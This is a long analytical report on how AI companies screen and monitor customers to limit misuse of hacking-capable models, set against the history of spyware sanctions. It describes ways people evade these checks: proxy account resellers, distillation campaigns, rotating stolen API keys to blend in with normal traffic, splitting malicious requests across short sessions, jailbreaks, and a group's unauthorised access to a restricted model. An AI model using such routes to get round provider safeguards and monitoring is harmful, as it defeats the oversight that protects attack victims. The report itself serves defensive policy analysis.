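Blaich did not explain how he had matched them, because WhatsApp feared that spyware makers would learn how to avoid detection. On 16 October, Judge Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt. She said WhatsApp had taken "a calculated risk" by limiting its evidence, but she did not find that NSO had obeyed the injunction (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). Apple had dropped its own suit against NSO in 2024 because of a similar concern about disclosure.

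Natalia Krapiva, a lawyer at the digital rights group Access Now, said that demanding such disclosure would "lead to complete impunity for the spyware industry". She overstates the danger, since WhatsApp won the original case, and courts can let lawyers and experts see secret evidence without publishing it. But the problem is real and would also affect AI companies. Anthropic and Google keep much of their evidence about state hackers private, and their public reports would probably not be enough to prove to a judge who was behind an account.

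Officials don't have this problem when they impose sanctions, because they can rely on unpublished intelligence and don't have to convince a judge first. But they can also lift sanctions without explaining why, as the Treasury did for the three Intellexa figures. WhatsApp's injunction, by contrast, does not lapse when a new president takes office.

Few victims could bring a case like WhatsApp's. WhatsApp had servers in California that NSO had used, a contract that NSO had broken, and the money for seven years of litigation. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO after finding Pegasus on their phones. A judge dismissed their case, an appeals court revived it, and on 30 September 2026 the lower court dismissed it again, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. The journalists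 plan to appeal.

### Why NSO was easier to hurt than Intellexa

NSO was a single well-known company that owed large debts to Western lenders and wanted American agencies as customers, so it needed most of what the United States could take away. Intellexa had spread its business across several countries and companies, and seems to have found customers who did not care about American disapproval.

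Spyware vendors may also have access to their customers' systems. In December 2026, Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleged that NSO had full access to what the previous Polish government had collected with Pegasus (Starks, *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*, 2026). NSO has long denied having such access. Amnesty International did not confirm Tusk's claim, but it said that NSO's internal documents show the company running the servers that deliver Pegasus, monitoring customers' systems and working closely with customers to keep the spyware running. It also found evidence that Intellexa could access its customers' systems remotely.

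If Amnesty is right, NSO's customers depend on it for more than new exploits, so any measure that disables NSO also disables them. An intelligence service that downloads a free agent framework and an open-weight model doesn't depend on anyone in this way, so bankrupting a vendor would not stop it.

Political support for sanctions was less steady than controlling spyware required. The December 2025 removals from the sanctions list gave spyware companies a reason to try waiting out a president, finding new owners and hiring the next president's friends. Vendors had been able to read the 2023 order as a warning that foreign abuses would lose them the world's most valuable customer, the US government. That warning also lost force when an American agency revived its contract with Paragon after the abuses in Italy had become public.

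Sanctions would probably work best against a company that sells AI hacking agents to police forces in many countries and runs them on models hosted by an American company. It would need that supplier every day, as S2T's surveillance platform needed Claude while it was being built. Sanctions would probably have less effect on a contractor like i-Soon, which sells to Chinese police and can build on Chinese models, and whose position is closer to that of Positive Technologies. The Treasury could do little more than freeze any dollar assets the contractor held and stop its managers from visiting the United States.

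## How does customer screening for AI hacking capability work, and whom does it stop?

A spyware company knows that its customer is a government because it negotiates with officials, installs the system and supports it for years. Even FinFisher, which allegedly disguised its Turkish sale on paper, knew who the buyer was. An official who reviews such a sale has to decide whether a known buyer should have the product.

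An AI company may have millions of customers, and most of them need only an email address and a payment card to open an account. A state hacker can easily open one and hide who they are. The operators of GTG-1002, for example, posed as security testers. The company therefore has to start by finding out who the customer is.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's ordinary models refuse much hacking work. Customers who want fewer refusals have to prove who they are and what they do, through schemes called trusted-access programmes. The companies check other customers less thoroughly.

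### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced the company's programme in February and explained the reasoning behind it with an example request, "find vulnerabilities in my code". A programmer might ask this to fix the code, and an intruder who had stolen the code might ask it to attack the owner. The wording doesn't show which of them is asking, so OpenAI decided to look at the person making the request.

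Ordinary users face two barriers. OpenAI trains its models to decline dangerous work, and classifiers can block a request before the model finishes answering it. OpenAI demonstrated the effect of trusted access using a known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. By default, GPT-5.5 refused to write an exploit for the flaw and offered defensive help, such as a program to check for vulnerable versions. For a trusted user, it built a deliberately vulnerable server and the code to attack it.

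In April OpenAI announced that it would admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and it added higher tiers. According to OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), customers in the top tiers would get GPT-5.4-Cyber, which the company had trained to refuse fewer requests. The model could also analyze compiled programs without their source code, which is usually unavailable for malware.

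In August OpenAI reorganised the scheme into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes the classifiers' blocks from general models, and Daybreak Red gives access to models trained for hacking work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as getting round a login or combining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them for ordinary users and 2.0% for Blue users, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%. Blue helps with work such as malware analysis but gives almost no extra help with an attack.

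Individuals can apply only for Blue. They need a paid plan and must show a government identity document to Persona, a company that checks identities for OpenAI. They also need a physical security key, a small device required to sign in. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* explains that the identity check ties a real person to the account, and the key then protects the account from thieves. OpenAI first set a deadline of 1 September 2026 for getting a key, then gave existing users until 1 October.

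Organisations go through a separate review for Red. Those that want GPT-6 Cyber, the newest specialised model, need a further approval, and OpenAI accepts requests to it only from approved internet addresses. OpenAI also bans trusted customers from reselling their access or building it into products for others. The stricter rule now applies to the most capable general models too, so GPT-6.2 Astra refuses Blue users as often as anyone else.

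### Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic introduced its scheme with Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, initially with a single level. *Cyber Verification Program*, the company's guide for applicants, describes the three tiers that replaced that level in October. Each tier covers the newest Sonnet, Opus and Mythos models.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | What they must show | Limit on users |
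|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming that a flaw is real | Individuals and organisations | Photo ID, plus business registration for an organisation, and a description of the work | None for organisations |
| Red Team Access | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Organisations | The above, plus evidence of an established testing team | 75 |
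| Specialized Access | Authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organisations | The above, plus authority to test such systems and a need that Red Team Access does not meet | 25 |

The evidence required for Red Team Access depends on the applicant. A testing firm can qualify with a recent public credit for reporting a flaw or with a recognised accreditation. A smaller firm without either must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers, publish information about its services, and supply a redacted contract, test report or client reference. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks, but high demand has caused delays. Defense Access decisions take about two days.

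Members may use the programme only on their own systems unless Anthropic approves a service for clients. In most cases they must also let the company keep a record of their requests, so its investigators can examine them if a member turns out to be an attacker. Some requests are off limits in every tier, including help with extortion and denial-of-service attacks, which flood a system with traffic until it fails.

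Anthropic also considers factors that certificates don't cover. It said in an earlier version of the guide that it considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews every Specialized Access applicant together with the US government.

### Project Glasswing

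Anthropic initially limited its strongest hacking model, Claude Mythos Preview, to invited organisations. In April 2026 it gave about 50 of them access so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners.

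By June those partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, choosing those whose software would cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. In October the partners moved into the Specialized Access tier.

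Impostors cannot apply to a scheme that takes no applications, but outsiders can still get in by other routes. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that members of a private Discord group gained access through a contractor on the day Anthropic announced the model. One member worked for the contractor, and the group guessed where the model was from details that had leaked out of another company. They reportedly did not use it for attacks.

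David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was inevitable because thousands of people at the partner companies probably had access. He also concluded that China must already have broken in. That does not follow, because a foreign spy may not have had a contact inside the contractor. The incident shows that screening an organisation reveals little about the individual people who work for it or its suppliers.

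In August, Anthropic began building Mythos into security products to let more people benefit from the model without giving it instructions. A customer might receive a suggested repair for a flaw, but cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the danger lies mostly in direct access. Removing direct access makes the customer's identity much less important, although a list of flaws in stolen code would still be useful to a thief.

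### What the checks prove

An identity document shows that a person exists, and matching it to a live photograph shows that this person is the one applying, but neither shows whom the person works for. A state can also issue a genuine passport in a false name, which ordinary fraudsters cannot do.

Business registration shows that a company exists, and a client reference or test report shows that it has done some work. A patient intelligence service could obtain all of these by setting up a testing firm in a permitted country, hiring two certified testers and waiting a year. Public credit for finding a flaw is better evidence of skill, but government hackers are also skilled, and a team that collects flaws can give one up to earn that credit.

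A record of honest work doesn't rule out crime either. One attacker, whom Anthropic linked to the ShinyHunters extortion gang, claimed to have earned $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two of the companies he had broken into and extorted. If so, a reference check with those companies could have made him look like a legitimate researcher.

For several of the security controls, such as background checks on staff, Anthropic relies on the applicant's own statement. Anthropic has a reason to expel a member whose statement was false, but an applicant who lies about these controls can still be admitted.

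### Rules on location and ownership

Both companies refused service in certain countries long before they checked professional credentials. Anthropic does not sell to customers in China, Russia or Iran. In September 2025 it extended the ban to companies controlled by owners from such countries, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that Chinese firms had been using Claude through foreign subsidiaries, and that Chinese law can force such firms to share data or help the intelligence services.

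The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* reports that the ban applies above 50% ownership, direct or indirect, and that Chinese groups have been opening more subsidiaries in Singapore to get American technology. The rule works best against a well-known company whose ownership is on record. It does not catch a firm with a 49% Chinese owner or one that hides its owner, and it does not apply to individuals. It also did not give Anthropic its users' nationalities, which became a problem when the US government asked about them in June 2026.

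A company can estimate a customer's location from internet addresses and payment cards, but customers can get around both checks with proxies, servers that pass on someone else's traffic so that a request from Shanghai appears to come from Tokyo. In one 30-day sweep of biological research, Anthropic found about 35 projects linked to institutions of hostile states, most of them ordinary civilian science. It concluded that such institutions routinely bypass its access controls.

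In January 2024 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed requiring American cloud providers, which rent out computing power, to identify their foreign customers and make their foreign resellers do the same. Providers would have had to record customers' names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses, and report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could be used for hacking.

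The proposal drew its authority from an order Donald Trump signed in January 2021 and from Joe Biden's 2023 order on AI. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. BIS had issued no final rule by mid-2025, and none appears to have followed, so the identification requirement is not law.

Even if the rule had been in force, it would have missed most of the hackers in the AI companies' reports. It covered computing on which customers run their own software, so it would have applied to someone who rented an American server to run an open-weight model, but not to someone with a ChatGPT subscription.

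### How people get round the checks

The best figures on evasion concern Chinese AI laboratories that Anthropic accuses of distillation. The laboratories were copying Claude's abilities rather than breaking into networks, but like state hackers, they needed steady access under a false identity.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges (a request and its answer). OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had also found ways around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security. In September, Anthropic attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories and gave totals for five of them.

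| Laboratory | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Accounts involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | Nearly 5,000 in one pool, plus a second pool |
| Moonshot AI | May to July | Over 23 million | 5,380 in a network that relayed its customers' requests |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | Partly shared with Alibaba |
| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | At least 273, used in rotation |
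| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | More than 1,500 |

That makes about 190 million exchanges. The increase since February does not necessarily reflect growth of the same size, because the periods differ and Anthropic may have become better at spotting the traffic. But the campaigns show that a ban does little to hinder a large organisation. When Anthropic closed Alibaba's first pool of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second.

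The laboratories mostly bought access from proxy services, known in the trade as transfer stations. These services open thousands of accounts with false names and fake or stolen cards, then sell access to people Anthropic will not serve. One account had a randomly generated email address and carried tens of thousands of messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers within days. A check on the account holder would at best identify the reseller.

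MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to it. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models and none of MiniMax's own, so Anthropic concluded that its purpose was to collect customers' exchanges for training. An ownership rule works only if someone discovers the owner, which in this case happened through an investigation of the service's behaviour.

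Intruders can avoid screening completely by using a stolen access key, the string of characters that identifies a customer's software to the AI provider. Members of the ShinyHunters group used one victim's key for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain.

The Cyber Verification Program addresses this by making keys for Defense Access expire within seven days, which would have cut the gang's access from three weeks to one. From 15 December 2026, members will have to stop using these keys and sign in by a method that leaves no long-lived secret to steal.

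Some people used Claude without knowing it. Anthropic found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had secretly passed some of their customers' requests to Claude and shown the customers its answers. One of these customers was probably connected to the Chinese army and wanted to analyse footage of a single person from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu. Another was a computer technician working with data from an agency linked to Russia's defence ministry. Both got Claude's answers without evading any check, because they had not tried to become Anthropic's customers.

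### Whom the checks stop

Screening most clearly affects people who need the strongest tools but have little money or organisational support. An anonymous amateur cannot pass an identity check with just a new email address, and a criminal who shows a real passport gives the police a good lead. Stolen identities and bought accounts cost money and may stop working at any time.

Contractors such as i-Soon are harder to classify. The rules on location and ownership bar a Chinese firm from openly joining Anthropic's programme, whatever certificates it holds. The two students in Changsha could not have openly joined either. But if they had moved to Singapore for a master's degree, an identity check would have found two real people with clean records, one of whom could cite a respectable internship.

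To get past screening, an intelligence service has to set up a cover company, recruit a citizen of a permitted country or steal a member's access. Intelligence services have done all of these things for decades, but each takes time and can go wrong. A cover company that applies for Red Team Access also attracts the scrutiny that such companies are meant to avoid.

The record so far is consistent with screening having some effect on misuse of the most capable models. Anthropic found no malicious hacking on Mythos and no attempt to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it did not offer to the general public. But the Discord group gained access on the first day, which makes it harder to credit the screening for this.

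Zhipu's attempt to copy Claude Fable's hacking ability helps separate the effect of screening from that of other safeguards. Fable is the version of Anthropic's top model that anyone can use, and it blocks risky hacking work. Zhipu had no trouble getting accounts, but it gave up because the blocks ruined the answers it collected. Its staff switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model, which they judged to have weaker safeguards.

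Screening matters because the ordinary model has blocks like these. Without them, nobody would bother to apply for the restricted model. Screening did not hinder GTG-20006, which ran a long espionage campaign on models that any customer could use. An intelligence service in that position has no reason to risk an application until it needs something the public models won't do.

### What screening costs defenders

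Applicants have to give up some privacy. Researchers who report flaws sometimes prefer to stay anonymous, because companies have threatened to sue them and some governments take an interest in what they know. To apply, they now need to send a passport to Persona. Ordinary Claude users may also face a check when they use certain features or during routine reviews, according to Forrester's *Anthropic’s Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Anthropic says it uses the data only to confirm identity, according to PYMNTS's *Claude Users Could Face New ID Checks*.

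The stored requests may be more sensitive than the passports, because a tester's conversations with Claude can describe exactly how to break into a client's network before the client has fixed anything. Anthropic exempts some organisations from storage and plans to let others keep the records on servers they control, but a small firm may have to choose between keeping its promises to clients and using the better model.

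Defenders outside the programmes also run into the blocks. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many of them faced high refusal rates across the leading models. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked after asking Claude to look for interesting patterns in the settings of Git, a program developers use to track code changes.

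Small teams have the most trouble getting an exemption. In a forum thread called *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software complained that Claude had become almost unusable inside Cursor, a popular coding tool. Anthropic's application form referred the developer to Cursor, whose staff replied that they were working on it and would serve large companies first. Anthropic has since made exemptions available through such tools, but only where the tool's maker supports them.

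Approved users can also lose access. In August 2026 a fault in OpenAI's verification system removed some individuals' Blue access. Users in the forum thread *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026) reported that when they followed the instructions to verify again, they found they were now ineligible, though nothing about them had changed. OpenAI apologised for the fault, but its support staff cannot override or explain a failed check, so a wrongly rejected researcher can do little except try again if the system allows it.

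Foreign defenders have less access to these tools than American ones. OpenAI does not offer Daybreak in every country. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named 17 organisations that had signed up to support the programme. All were American, and eight were from banking and investment. Glasswing has spread further, but Anthropic had invited only about 200 organisations by June, when it thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would probably need the best tools. Defenders in countries that Anthropic does not serve cannot buy Claude from it.

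### Who decides who is a defender

In April OpenAI wrote that it was neither practical nor appropriate to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves. It wanted to use objective criteria and automated checks instead of personal judgement. Clear criteria reduce favouritism, but OpenAI still chooses them, and the users who failed the August recheck found an automated decision no easier to contest than a human one. Anthropic relies more on judgement and reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion.

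BIS also makes debatable export decisions, but it applies published regulations, and a company refused a licence can appeal. In an Associated Press story published by WDBO as *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, John Thickstun, a Cornell University computer scientist, described the AI companies as making value judgements for society without "democratic or deliberative oversight". He was speaking about AI safety in general, but his point applies strongly to customer screening. A company that refuses a testing firm may be deciding whether that firm can compete with rivals that were accepted.

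Government involvement in the highest tier solves only part of this problem. The US government has intelligence about front companies that Anthropic lacks, and it answers to American voters. But its role in the reviews also gives it influence over which foreign power companies and banks can use the best American model to test their systems.

### Withholding a model

A company can postpone these choices by holding back the model. OpenAI delayed GPT-6 Astra in August 2026 after tests showed it had reached the company's "Critical" level for hacking, and released it the next month. In November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

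Withholding a model keeps out even a state hacker with a perfect cover story, but it also keeps out every defender the company has not invited. The company still has to screen its staff and contractors, as the Discord group showed. The Russian-speaking gang GTG-50020 tried to get an unreleased Claude model by attacking AI companies directly.

The value of the delay depends on how soon competitors release comparable models. Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have models as strong as Mythos within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards against misuse. If it was right, holding back a model gains some months. Those months are worth less if defenders cannot use the model to find flaws that need fixing, which is the best argument for giving some of them early access.

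## What can usage monitoring catch that identity checks miss?

An identity check establishes who applied for an account, but not what the customer does afterwards or whether someone else has taken over the account. In spring 2026 a French-speaking political activist spent a month using Claude to break into European political parties, media outlets and think tanks, entirely on other people's accounts. The activist searched public software packages for access keys that Anthropic's customers had left exposed. Rotating between these keys blended the attacks in with the owners' normal traffic, so only the work itself looked suspicious.

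Monitoring can also reveal what customers have hidden. Staff at three Iranian propaganda institutions used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to get around Anthropic's ban on users in Iran. They then told Claude where they were, whom they worked for and what their jobs were.

AI companies monitor in layers. The cheapest is an automatic check on each request, and the most expensive is a team of investigators.

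### Classifiers on single requests

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes which hacking requests the model's classifiers block. They block clearly harmful requests, such as one for a chain of exploits, and ambiguous ones, such as one to search code for flaws. They also block some requests that are probably harmless, a group Anthropic calls a "safety margin".

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Many work on only one narrow kind of request, and if that request falls within the margin, the user gets something that was probably harmless anyway. A universal jailbreak is much more serious because it would unlock a whole class of harmful work. Anthropic knew of none for Fable 5 at the end of June 2026, but thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks.

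A classifier that judges one request at a time has little evidence of misuse if the request looks innocent. Several groups of state hackers posed as legitimate testers and split their work into small pieces. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from one Iranian malware developer, but Anthropic found that its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over many short sessions.

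### Signals from a whole account

A company can see more if it looks at an account's requests together. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* gives the example of a user who asks about weaknesses in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks what security tools can detect. Either question alone could come from a student. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives another example, a user who sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. Each attempt on its own looks like an odd question, but the series is obviously an attack on the safeguards.

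The same method can catch a thief using a customer's key. If a bank's account has been used to summarise loan documents for a year and suddenly starts scanning servers in another country, something is wrong, even if each scan might be legitimate. The French-speaking activist rotated between keys to try to defeat this kind of check.

According to Anthropic, GTG-1002's operators posed as testers long enough to start their attacks, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection.

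### Links between accounts

State operators rarely depend on one account. Anthropic banned 16 accounts that belonged to two units linked to Iran's security agencies. It also found someone in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news.

Investigators connect accounts through shared servers, repeated instructions and similar working habits. A Russian team that used Claude to write software for attack drones had nine accounts, but it used eight of them only for ordinary freelance work, so nobody could have found those eight by reading their requests.

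Links between accounts can also mislead. Two groups of accounts tied to Chinese police and security bodies used the same exit point of a commercial VPN, but many unrelated customers might have used it too. Such a match is worth investigating but is a poor reason to ban anyone.

The best evidence linking an account to known hackers sometimes comes from outside the AI company. Anthropic (2025) describes four accounts that North Korean hackers opened in October 2024. The hackers reused internet addresses and domains that Google and the security firm Silent Push had already published. Anthropic's system banned two of the accounts immediately, and the hackers abandoned the other two without sending a request. An identity check might have accepted a convincing false name.

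### Investigations, bans and warnings

People have to work out what the automatic systems have found. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the GTG-1002 operation, banned accounts as it found them, and used Claude to analyse the large amount of data involved.

Banned users keep whatever they have already made. The consultant who used Claude to design Mali's phone interception system had built it to run on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the consultant's design work but had no effect on the system. A weapons group in Yemen had already built a simulation toolkit that worked offline. Banned users also come back. Anthropic expected the Bangladeshi operator to try again and built detectors for their habits.

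The company can also warn the victims, because an agent's requests contain the names and addresses of the systems it is attacking. A warning may let a victim shut the attacker out before the data is stolen, but if it comes late it mainly helps with the clean-up. Anthropic did not publish how soon it warned the organisations that GTG-1002 had targeted.

In June 2026 Anthropic promised to show the US government its threat reports before publication and to notify it of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. The company has made no such public promise to other governments, including those of many victims.

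### The study of 832 banned accounts

The most detailed public evidence on what monitoring catches comes from Anthropic staff. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out accounts banned for this reason that lacked enough detail to show what the user had been doing.

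The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' methods. It lists 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or stealing data, and many techniques for each. The researchers recorded 13,873 uses of 482 techniques.

They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points depended on the user's intentions, skill and efforts to avoid detection, and up to 35 on how much the model could help, including whether the user had a tool that could act automatically. The remaining 30 depended on the actual or possible harm. Claude graded the users' technical skill from their requests.

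Writing malware was the most common use, found in 560 accounts (67.3%). Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used AI for lateral movement, moving from one machine to others inside a network. Most of the users therefore wanted help preparing an attack, but the sample contains only people Anthropic caught. The real share of lateral movement may be higher, because a request to log in to another server looks more like ordinary administration than a request to hide a program from antivirus software does.

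The share of accounts with a medium or higher risk score rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Users also did more once inside a network. Searches for valid accounts there rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6%. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk, and the study can't separate this effect from a change in the users.

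### Why older signs of skill mislead

Security teams used to judge how dangerous an attacker was partly by how many techniques they used, because each one took time to learn. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled Claude users in the study averaged about 16 techniques, nearly as many as the most skilled, who averaged about 20.

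The number of techniques was also only weakly correlated with the risk score, at 0.27 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The choice of tool was no better a guide to risk, since 80% of the users had Claude Code. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts, but Guru and colleagues gave it the maximum score of 100.

The study's best single indicator was lateral movement. The 54 accounts that used it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. This gap is partly built into the method, because the score counts harm and someone already moving through a network has usually done some. The researchers expect the indicator to weaken as more people use AI for lateral movement. They think a more informative indicator will be the program that an attacker builds around the model to link the stages of an attack and run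 them without supervision.

That is probably right about state hackers, but a commercial penetration-testing agent also links the stages together and runs them unsupervised. Its requests may look just like GTG-1002's, and the difference is whether the network's owner has agreed. In these cases monitoring depends on screening, because a company that already knows an account belongs to an established testing firm can ask the firm which client it is working for.

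### How long state operations lasted

Anthropic has published some details of timing, which vary enormously between cases.

| Operation | Time before Anthropic stopped it | How Anthropic found it |
|---|---|---|
| North Korean accounts, October 2024 | None, as the hackers sent no requests | Addresses and domains that other firms had published |
| Chinese campaign against Vietnam, reported August 2025 | Nine months | A one-off search by investigators |
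| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Start date not published; ten days of investigation and bans after detection | Sustained activity |
| Russian state-media editor covering Moldova | Probably two months or more | Internal detection systems |

In the most worrying campaign, against Vietnam, hackers used Claude in nearly every phase and appear to have broken into major telecommunications companies and government databases. Anthropic's routine systems did not detect the hackers, and the company built new detectors only afterwards.

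The figure for the Russian editor is an estimate. The editor was spreading false claims about Moldova's president before the 28 September 2025 election, and Anthropic's report covers operations it disrupted from December on.

Four cases from one company are too few to show a trend, and the worst case is also one of the oldest. The cases do suggest that monitoring is quickest when there is something familiar to detect. The North Korean hackers used known equipment, while the group attacking Vietnam could be detected only by its behaviour, which did not stand out for nine months.

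A provider that needs a day to confirm misuse will often find that the tool is already finished. In 2025, another Anthropic investigation found that malware had appeared on VirusTotal, a public scanning service, within two hours of Claude writing it for a Russian-speaking developer.

### Why most alarms are false

State hackers are a tiny fraction of an AI company's customers, which limits even a very good detector. Suppose a company has 10 million accounts, 100 of them run by state hackers. Its automatic system flags 95% of the state accounts and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Investigators review every flag and keep 90% of the correct ones and 1% of the false ones.

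| Stage | State accounts | Ordinary accounts |
|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 |
| After the automatic system | 95 | About 10,000 |
| After the second review | About 86 | About 100 |

After the first stage, fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. If the company banned everyone flagged, it would shut out about 10,000 innocent customers to catch 95 hackers. The second review makes the list usable, but more than half of the customers still on it have done nothing wrong, and 14 of the state accounts are not on it.

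The review would also take about 2,500 hours at 15 minutes per flag, more than a year's full-time work for one person. If the company repeated it every month, it would need a permanent team of more than a dozen people.

The company gains most by reducing false alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate would remove about 5,000 innocent accounts from the first list, while perfect detection would add only five state accounts. But a detector set to flag fewer innocent customers usually misses more hackers too.

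Customer screening changes these numbers. Suppose 10,000 verified users have access to a stronger model and five are impostors. With the same error rates, the automatic system would flag nearly all five and about ten honest users, which a reviewer could easily check in an afternoon. In practice, honest testers do things that look like attacks, so the false-alarm rate would be higher. A 5% rate would produce about 500 false flags, which is still manageable. Screening and monitoring therefore work better together than either does alone.

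### The classifier of July 2026

Anthropic added a stricter classifier to Fable 5 when it restored the model on 1 July 2026, because the US government had objected to a reported way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic says the new classifier blocks that technique in more than 99% of cases. The drawback is that users whose requests are blocked get an answer from the weaker Opus 4.8 instead, though they are notified of the block.

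Anthropic admits the classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but it has not published how many more. The 99% figure covers a single technique, so it doesn't show how well the classifier would do against a new one. Anthropic had also found that weaker models could do what Fable did with the technique, which suggests that blocking it prevented little harm.

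Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, argues in the company's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that defenders bear most of this burden. Defenders write and debug code every day, and most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Attackers can keep using GPT-5.5, open-weight models or foreign ones. Moussouris saw a similar problem as a member of the American delegation that renegotiated the Wassenaar controls on intrusion software.

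Moussouris is right that blocking affects attackers and defenders unequally. A blocked attacker needs only one other route, as Zhipu's staff found when they gave up on Fable. A hospital can also switch models, but it may have a contract with one provider and no time to compare others. But a blocked defender still gets an answer from Opus 4.8, so the usual loss is some quality and speed. She doesn't measure that loss either, so it is hard to say whether the July classifier did more harm than good.

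Evidence from before July suggests the margin was already wide. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that when independent testers tried to evaluate Fable 5 in June, it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8, a weaker model. On one test, ProgramBench, it switched to the weaker model 100% of the time.

*Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes how Anthropic consulted experts, wrote a more detailed account of harmless uses, and retrained its biology classifier on new examples. The new version flags far fewer harmless requests. This approach may be harder to apply to hacking, because defenders and attackers often make the same request.

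### Customers whose data the company does not keep

Some business customers have an arrangement called zero data retention, under which the provider discards their requests and answers after processing them. Banks, hospitals and law firms want this because they have promised to keep their clients' information private. Classifiers still check each request as it arrives, but the provider can't review past requests or answers.

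Anthropic ended the arrangement for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. It now keeps requests and answers for 30 days, because state espionage and similar campaigns only become visible across many requests. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read them by default. A small group of approved reviewers can look at flagged material, and each time they do, it is recorded in a log they can't alter.

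The rule doesn't apply to Anthropic's less capable models, which all the hackers in its September report used. The company also normally deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it, so a group that spread its work over nine months, like the one that attacked Vietnam, might never have enough activity on file at one time to look suspicious.

Some customers refused the rule, and by August OpenAI was offering them an alternative, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems compare a customer's requests over time while the content stays on the customer's servers or under encryption that only the customer can unlock. If the systems flag any activity, OpenAI receives its type and severity,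 but not the text.

In September Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which was due to reach customers in stages from the autumn. Customers can store the monitoring data themselves and choose to have warnings go to their own staff, without review by Anthropic staff. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says the company worked on it with more than 100 customers. In the meantime, eligible customers can use Fable for their own internal work without any data retention, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

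This design suits a bank whose key has been stolen, because the bank wants to know and can cancel the key. The bank does need staff to read the warnings, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out. The design would be useless against a front company, which would just be notified that its own attack had been detected. The protection therefore depends on how Anthropic screens customers for eligibility.

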